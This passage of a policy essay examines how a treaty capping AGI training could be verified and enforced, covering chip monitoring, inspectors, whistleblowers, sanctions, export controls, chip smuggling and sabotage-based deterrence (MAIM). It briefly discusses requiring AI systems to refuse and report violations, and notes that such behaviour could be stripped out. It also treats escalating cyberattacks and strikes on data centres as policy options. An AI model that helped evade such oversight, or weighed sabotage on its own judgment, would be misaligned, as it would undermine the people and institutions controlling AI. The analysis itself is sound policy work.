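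The log contains everything a rival would need to copy the model. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of such information, in a world that needs this kind of treaty, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. The work would therefore have to be repeated on a separate cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected side controls the room and everything that leaves it. The room might need metal shielding to block radio signals. Ideally, only a short answer would come out, such as whether the log was accurate.

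Nobody has built such a cluster for two rival governments, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method is one to five years away. Even a perfect match would prove only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would still have to account for what the chips did the rest of the time.

### Checks built into the chips

In principle, AI chips could keep their own records. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Some also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. With strong versions of both, a chip could sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data it used. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on models.

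These features would offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but their security record is poor. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also each have to trust certificates from chips designed by the other country's companies.

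Another approach is to put the security in a separate processor next to the AI chip. Under a proposal called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), this processor would monitor the chip from inside a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Technicians could fit this to existing chips, and both governments could examine the simpler processor more easily than a complete AI chip. Scher and Thiergart expect FlexHEG to take two to five years. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited a similar 2024 estimate for secure chips and wrote that they knew of no significant progress since.

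Some designs would make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. This would enforce the treaty as well as check compliance, but a government might reasonably fear that its rival would withhold licences during an unrelated crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspecting side see every licence but not refuse any.

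### Inspectors on site

Until the technology matures, states could rely on human inspectors, who can judge what a cluster is doing without new hardware if they can read the code on it. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can often make up for immature technology. There are good precedents for a permanent presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

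Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include repeating declared work. They are optimistic about declared sites because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If a violation needs less computing power, hidden sites become much harder to find, but they argue that this alone doesn't weaken control over chips that inspectors are already watching.

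Koopmanschap and Barten's argument depends heavily on cutting the power as a last resort. The MIRI draft requires this whenever the available methods cannot give enough assurance, and a chip without power cannot train a model. But inspectors might shut down computers that were being used legitimately, and a government that depended on the chips for its hospitals or its army would resist. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the control would work technically.

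The table compares the checks. The lead times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024.

| Check | What it can establish | Lead time | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | The chips are doing nothing | Under a year | Very little |
| Network limits | The chips are not part of a very large training run | Under a year | Very little |
| Inspectors reading code | What the code would make the chips do | No major research needed | Models, methods and users' data |
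| Power readings after a look at the code | The chips are still doing approved work | Under two years | Code, for short periods |
| Repeating samples of declared work | The operator's log is accurate | One to five years | Models, data and code, if the trusted cluster leaks |
| FlexHEG | Which operations the chip performs | Two to five years | Models and code, if the security fails |

### How much can a state safely reveal?

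The most revealing checks on a data centre also tend to be the riskiest for the state being inspected. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this as a general problem in arms control. An inspection must reveal enough to convince a rival that a state is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack that state or catch up with it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they may fail to agree even though both would prefer limits to an arms race.

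Past treaties worked partly because the two sides found things they could safely reveal. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Under the INF treaty, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile factory and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory.

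Counting AI chips is a similar kind of inspection. A rival that learns the address of a data centre could target it, but Washington and Moscow accepted the same risk for their missile bases. Inspecting the contents of the chips carries a further risk, because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model itself. A single leak during an inspection could give a rival the result of several years' work.

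The inspectors' equipment could also be a security risk, since a sensor next to a chip might contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, identical devices that both sides design or examine together. A random sample would be taken apart to check that nobody has added anything, and the inspected state would limit how much data the devices could send out.

How serious the conflict is depends on the treaty's compute cap. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could learn a lot from network limits and power readings while seeing almost no code. They would need to see much more under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because nearly every substantial job in a large data centre could matter. The lower cap gives more warning of a breach, as the search for hidden sites showed, but at declared sites it requires states to expose more of what they most want to protect.

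### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

All these checks concern the amount of computation, but an AGI is dangerous because of its ability. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will be 27 times lower after three years. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

The smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. After three years, sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would do the work that takes about 430 today. To give the same protection, the treaty would have to lower the limit to 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of an H100. It would then apply to single chips and before long to home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want any government to monitor.

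Progress may be faster than this. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the yearly improvement at about six times, though with very wide uncertainty. At that rate, developers would need 216 times less computation after three years. The difference matters for how long a treaty can last. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows, so a model of the same ability would fit under the limit after

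log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years at the slower rate, or log 500 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3.5 years at the faster one.

Neither rate reliably predicts progress under a treaty. Both describe a period when companies could spend freely on research and test their ideas in large training runs, and a ban on those runs would probably slow progress. But improvements can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. If a treaty lowered its limits on a fixed schedule, they could not be adjusted in time for another jump of that size.

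AI may speed up the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work they led, so the figures are weak evidence of the exact share. But if the trend is real, a government could make progress with far fewer researchers than it needs today.

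Researchers disagree about how to respond. Scher and colleagues want a treaty to restrict research as well as computing. Baker and colleagues think nobody can hold back a given level of ability indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced models and give societies time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. They also mention rules on expensive research experiments as a way to gain more time, though with significant drawbacks. If Scher and colleagues are right that some dangers have no adequate defence, extra time would not be enough, and a treaty would have to control research despite the difficulties.

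### Checking on researchers

Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method fits on a few pages, and one person can memorise it and take it abroad, so the MIRI draft relies on checking people.

The number of people to watch is manageable, at least at the top of the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted the 2,708 contributors that six companies had listed for their models, then added an allowance for companies that publish no such lists. Probably only hundreds of people are essential to frontier work. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so a government could recruit someone nobody was watching.

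Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and would track where they were employed. If thirty specialists in training methods left their jobs in the same month and had no apparent new employer, other governments would have reason to ask questions. This evidence would be weak by itself, because people also retire, fall ill or join companies that don't publicise their work. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include this kind of tracking.

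The two countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. An auditor who attends meetings and talks to staff every day would learn much more than a visitor, but would also see commercial and perhaps military secrets. Inspectors also check medium-sized training runs. These runs are allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

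Researchers might have little reason to cooperate if the treaty had just ended their careers. The draft's commentary cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their knowledge. A similar programme for AI researchers would cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

### Whistleblowers

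Insiders can reveal things that sensors cannot record, such as a project's purpose. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith. Their confidentiality agreements would not apply to such reports, and a state that punished them would commit a further breach. Other parties would offer them and their families asylum, with travel documents and a safe route out.

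Rewards could encourage more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe how the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An AI treaty would not automatically produce fines on that scale, so the parties would have to fund the rewards themselves.

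Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and they support the technical checks. If a state tampered with its chips or falsified its logs, some of its engineers would have to know. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures don't include everyone who built and maintained the data centres. As AI takes over more of this work, there will be fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that parties could require AI systems doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Somebody could remove that behaviour, but they would then be another possible witness.

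### Would these checks work in a closed state?

The human checks are weakest where the government can read people's messages, stop them from travelling and punish their relatives. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might prevent employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person meetings as a partial remedy. If inspectors see every specialist twice a year, nobody draws attention by talking to them. But the draft lets officials from the researcher's own state oversee the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and a Chinese engineer is unlikely to reveal a secret programme in front of a Chinese official.

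The offer of asylum has a similar weakness, because it helps only people who can leave. A government could let its most important scientists travel only if their families stayed at home. That would violate the spirit of the draft, but other states could do little for the families.

The weapons inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war show how hard such interviews are to interpret. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, reported in January 2003 that the people they had approached in Baghdad would speak only with an Iraqi official present or at a government office. Many observers took this as a sign of guilt. After the war, investigators found that Iraq no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The scientists had been afraid to speak privately,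 but inspectors could not tell from this what the government was hiding.

A large secret project would still be risky for a closed state, because it would need hundreds of trustworthy people and one defector could expose it, as Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and chips, but accept that it might miss a few researchers with ordinary computers. Interviews that uncover nothing are therefore weak evidence that no such small team exists.

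A small team could not build an AGI on its own with present methods, because even a much better training method needs many chips to produce a frontier model. Its government would have to use declared chips, which inspectors monitor, or run a hidden cluster. Monitoring chips therefore gives some protection against secret research, but that protection weakens as training methods improve.

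## What can other states do without force?

Other states can question a violator in private, accuse it in public, withdraw the treaty's benefits, or cut off its access to chips, rented computers and banks. Cutting off chips is the most promising response, because an AGI programme can hardly grow without new ones. But it works slowly, and it would be hardest to use against the United States and China, the states most able to build AGI, which would also have to lead the enforcement.

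### From a private query to the Security Council

Any party can, acting alone, query a suspected violator privately or accuse it publicly. A private query may clear up an honest mistake, but it puts almost no pressure on a violator. A public accusation can frighten off investors and suppliers, though the accuser may have to reveal how it got its evidence.

Suspending a violator's treaty benefits puts pressure on it only if it needs them. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Losing that access would hurt a country with few chips of its own more than it would hurt the United States or China, which would be providing it.

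Financial sanctions can work within days if the United States takes part, because banks around the world need dollars. In September 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere stopped dealing with the country for fear of the same treatment. But North Korea boycotted the nuclear talks in response and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

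Governments can also apply financial pressure without the United Nations. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks treat those countries as riskier. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund found in 2021 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after the task force put a country on its "grey list". In 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist the country, so this tool also seems weaker against large states.

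The UN Security Council can order every member state to apply sanctions. To do so, it needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The timings in the table are rough.

| Response | Cost to the violator | How soon it bites | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Almost none | It rarely does | Any one party |
| Public accusation | Reputation; wary investors and suppliers | Days to months | Any one party |
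| Suspension of treaty benefits | Shared infrastructure and trade with parties | Weeks to months | All other parties, or one whose position the breach has radically changed |
| Denial of chips and equipment | Slower growth; existing chips keep working | Months for chips, years for equipment | A few supplier states |
| Cuts to remote computing | Rented capacity, but not its own chips | Hours, once providers act | States that host the data centres or supply their chips |
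| Financial sanctions | Frozen assets; dearer trade and borrowing | Days for banks, years for the economy | The United States, preferably with Europe and Japan |
| Security Council sanctions | Penalties that all UN members must apply | Weeks to years | Nine members, with no veto |

### What the law allows

The right to suspend a treaty after a material breach covers only that treaty. States can set aside other obligations through countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they were not a response to another state's breach. For example, a government that had promised in a trade agreement to supply chips could stop deliveries to the violator. It might also freeze the violator's central bank reserves, which the law on state immunity normally protects.

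Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state must call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate before it takes countermeasures, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights in the meantime. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. Filing a chip register late would not justify freezing a country's reserves, but hiding a cluster of 100,000 chips might. Countermeasures must also aim to bring the violator back into compliance, be reversible as far as possible, and stop once it complies.

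Normally only an injured state may take countermeasures. If a state breached an AI treaty, every other party would probably count as injured, since the International Law Commission's commentary treats disarmament treaties this way.

A state that never joined the treaty has not breached it, so other states cannot take countermeasures against it. They can still refuse to trade with it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty obliges it to. Members of the World Trade Organization have such obligations to one another, but the organization's rules make an exception for essential security interests. Parties to an AI treaty could therefore lawfully deny a non-party chips, loans and visas, but would find it much harder to justify seizing its property.

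### North Korea and the record of sanctions

North Korea is the only state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. It first gave notice in 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of a secret uranium programme. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993.

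The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council a month after the country withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Almost four years passed between the withdrawal and the sanctions, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4.

The harshest UN sanctions came in 2016 and 2017, after several more tests. They banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. But it kept its weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads. Support for the sanctions has also weakened. China and Russia vetoed new ones in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones.

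Sanctions have a better record in general, but they still usually fail. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 episodes and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent. The rate was 51 per cent when the goal was a modest change of policy and about 30 per cent when it was a major one. Giving up an AGI programme would be a major change. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, force had settled the dispute or the target had never conceded.

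These figures probably understate the effect of threats, because they omit governments that back down early. Nicholas Miller found in 2014 that sanctions rarely stopped a nuclear programme already under way but did discourage countries that depended on the United States from starting one. In the 1970s, for instance, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened to reduce its support. An AI treaty would therefore do better to fix its penalties in advance than to negotiate them after a state has cheated.

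### Cutting the supply of chips

North Korea had its own uranium and reactor, whereas almost no state can make its own advanced AI chips. Only a few companies make the processors, the memory and the chipmaking machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also point to advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a single unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and no other company matches its scale and quality. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could halt all production of frontier chips if they had to, because so few factories are involved.

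Surprisingly few treaty proposals would restrict access to AI hardware. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on the equipment to make them, and only the MIRI draft would stop non-parties from renting computers in the cloud. Without that measure, a state that cannot buy chips can rent them abroad.

Cutting off a state's supply of new chips doesn't affect the chips it already has. IFP expected China's AI computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If all new supply had stopped for that year, China would still have had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about half the forecast total. Denying chipmaking equipment takes even longer to have an effect, since a factory can keep using the machines it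 owns. The supplier can shorten the delay by withholding spare parts and maintenance.

### How well American controls on China have worked

US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since 2022, provide some evidence of what chip denial can do. By late 2026 they had slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. Clever engineering explains part of why the gap between models is so small. American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

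Chinese developers have also kept getting American chips. *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Washington bans sales of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin series, but allows the weaker H200 under conditions and takes 25 per cent of the revenue. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since December 2025, and that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

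Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, according to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026). The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia hardware with a total power of over 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since countries often record the same trade differently.

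Chips have reached China by fairly ordinary routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some that arrived through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men in connection with the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia. According to the indictment, as reported by Tom's Hardware, $510 million worth went on to China, and the defendants moved identification labels onto substitute servers to fool auditors.

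Even Epoch's lowest figure is worrying for an AI treaty, because it is nearly three times the 100,000 H100s that could complete a Grok 4-sized training run in about four months. The chips are spread among many buyers, few of whom could assemble them into one secret cluster, but a government could try. Smuggling would be harder if a treaty tracked each chip from the factory, and harder still if the Chinese government helped to stop it.

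### The restrictions of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent banned chips in a foreign data centre. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power that month, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap.

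Under the rule, which The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes in detail, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives companies with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is therefore

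12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s.

That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but at half their peak speed they would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 31 days. A treaty with a limit that low would need a much stricter rule on renting.

Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the supplier reports the sale. The department could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that data centres inside the United States are not covered, though it expects officials to clarify this.

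The rule could affect development within months. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. It also cites a person familiar with the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A government programme would probably have a stockpile too, so the rule may hurt companies without one before it affects the programme a treaty needs to stop.

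Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that if Washington also ended H200 sales and stopped smuggling, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would be 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 6 to 1. But enforcement is uncertain. A week after the rule came out, Trump helped to restore Jensen Huang, a leading opponent of strict controls, as Nvidia's chief executive.

### China's own chips

Export controls also encourage the target state to make its own chips. Chinese suppliers have gained ground since the controls began. Nvidia's share of AI chip shipments to Chinese data centres fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to research firm IDC's figures in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Beijing has helped domestic suppliers by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip.

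Those shares count chips rather than computing power, so they overstate Huawei's strength. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide. Memory is the main bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times.

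Huang and others argue that tighter controls speed up China's self-sufficiency and waste the influence that comes from selling to it. This is partly true, but China was paying for a domestic chip industry well before 2022 and would hardly have stopped if Washington had kept selling. Rhodium's projections suggest that the result depends mostly on how fast Chinese production grows. Under strict enforcement, the American advantage in 2030 would be 17 to 1 if it grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows fast.

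Every year of controls before a treaty gives China more reason to build chip factories that foreign governments cannot switch off, and once it has them, the threat to withhold chips becomes much weaker. IFP forecasts that in 2027 about 35 per cent of China's computing power, equivalent to some 3 million H100s, will come from chips not designed in America. One per cent of that computing power could match Grok 4's training run in about a year. Withholding chips may therefore help the United States stay ahead of China, but it can no longer keep China below a treaty limit.

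### When the violator is also an enforcer

Economic pressure would work best against a country other than the United States or China. Scher and colleagues think that if those two stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country could catch up with them within a couple of years. Such a country would need foreign chips, dollars and trade with at least one of the two powers. If they acted together, it would have no protector like the one North Korea found in China.

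Since a great power could veto any Security Council resolution against it, other governments would have to organise sanctions themselves, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days and banned exports of many chips. Russia sold more oil to China and India, bought Western electronics through third countries, and continued the war for years. Sanctioning China would probably be harder, because its economy is much larger than Russia's and many more countries depend on it.

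China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move widely seen as a reply to new chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It restricted rare earths the following year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and that its controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027 but could reinstate it if Washington enforces the November rule strictly.

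Fear of retaliation already weakens enforcement. American officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had also smuggled some into China. Megaspeed denies this. The Commerce Department took months to put the company on a trade blacklist, and Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A secret AGI project would be far more serious than one company's exports, but the evidence would probably be less clear, and a president who wanted a trade deal would have the same reasons to wait.

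If the United States were the violator, other states would have even less leverage. It controls the dollar, has the largest stock of AI chips and is home to the companies that design most of them. China could cut off minerals, which would hurt American industry but would not stop data centres already running. Washington gave way over tariffs, but it might accept much greater harm if it believed AGI was close.

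### What the supplier countries could do

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have more influence over chips than over almost anything else in world politics. No country can now make frontier AI chips in large numbers without Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories, Japanese materials and equipment, and memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If the four acted together, they could prevent either great power from expanding its computing capacity quickly, but they could do nothing about the chips it already had.

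They have mostly used this influence to support Washington. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and American senators have proposed bills to make the Netherlands and Japan match all US controls on Chinese chipmakers. After the November rule, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a single report, BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

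Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California. The United States also claims the right to require licences for chips made abroad with American technology, so it could retaliate against the suppliers.

States that confront China risk economic retaliation too. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. A supplier that acts alone can expect similar retaliation.

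If the treaty required all suppliers to stop deliveries after a finding of serious breach, none would have to choose whether to confront a great power. But under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each block such a finding. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might later join the council. Council seats would give the supplier countries a say in enforcement, but they could act against either of the two leading powers only if the voting rule changed.

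## Would sabotage or military force work?

Sanctions and chip controls leave a violator with the chips it already has. Other states could try to disable those chips by sabotage or military attack. Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that this would delay an AGI programme, perhaps by months or a few years, but would seldom end it. If the violator were the United States or China, an attack could also start a nuclear war.

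### What the MIRI draft would authorise

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take a Protective Action if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working on ASI in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. Attacks are a last resort, so the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, though it can skip these in an emergency. The party may then sabotage the project through computer networks, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force.

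The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the attack to annex territory, overthrow a government or take resources. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ended, once the violator has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat is over.

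The draft also protects a state that takes a measured Protective Action. The other parties, including the one under attack, promise not to treat the action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. For example, if Chinese missiles destroyed an illegal data centre in Texas, the United States would have promised in advance not to retaliate.

Parties can take a Protective Action without prior approval. The council reviews it afterwards and can respond to an unjustified attack with sanctions or by recommending Protective Actions against the attacker. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines for settling disputes would persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

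These rules have gaps. The draft does not define "credible evidence" or require the public statement to include any evidence. The United States and China could each veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified, so the review would restrain only other countries. The promise not to retaliate covers only attacks that meet the article's conditions, and a government whose data centre had been attacked could easily decide that the attack did not meet them.

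Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. They made it explicit because they think the treaty depends on deterrence, and because written rules can forbid abuses. That is a fair reason to include the article, but the promise of restraint would matter most between nuclear powers, where a government would be least likely to keep it.

### Deterrence without a treaty

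Rivals might threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect it to arise by default and recommend that governments make it more stable.

One argument for deterrence is that a state with sole control of ASI could develop weapons that defeat every rival, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. Other states could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. On this view, they would rather wreck the project than let it finish, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

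The attacks escalate in steps. Governments begin with espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders tamper with the training to make the model worse. Governments then launch open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes on the data centre. Beyond that, a state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

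In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds more extreme possibilities, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics across the country. He thinks governments are much less likely to choose these than cyberattacks.

The threat can deter only if a rival can see the project, both sides roughly know what would provoke an attack, the project is vulnerable, and there is time to attack before ASI arrives. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that present conditions are favourable because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and protecting a project would take so much money and time that its owner might fall behind. It proposes "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done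 entirely by AI systems, as the red line.

### Could a rival recognise the red line in time?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this red line comes too late and is too vague. A laboratory can hand over AI research to its models one task at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. By Anthropic's own count, its models came to lead about a quarter of its AI research within six months in 2026. A foreign government would have struggled to decide in which of those months to act.

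Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and better tools can make it more capable after training. A foreign intelligence agency knows even less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular because a state would have to threaten an attack over a red line that it could not monitor until the inspections began. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that states' limited ability to observe each other threatens the logic and stability of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

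Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to act. If it took only days or weeks, they say, states could agree on earlier red lines.

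The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would recognise a national blackout as a serious attack, whereas the automation of research looks like ordinary business until very late. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. A vague threshold may make a cautious government slow down, but it also makes it easier for two governments to misjudge each other.

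### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

Developers save copies of a model during training. If somebody corrupts the run, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. Attacks on hardware can do lasting damage but may reach only part of it. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. If an attack destroyed the same share of a site with 100,000 H100s, and the other chips kept working, a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take

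117 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 131 days instead of 117.

An attack that small would delay the training run by two weeks. If missiles destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, the run would take more than three years, assuming the state had no other chips.

The same essay draws on war games in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but no espionage, cyberattack or missile strike halted development. The essay describes the sample as limited, and war-game results depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote the rules.

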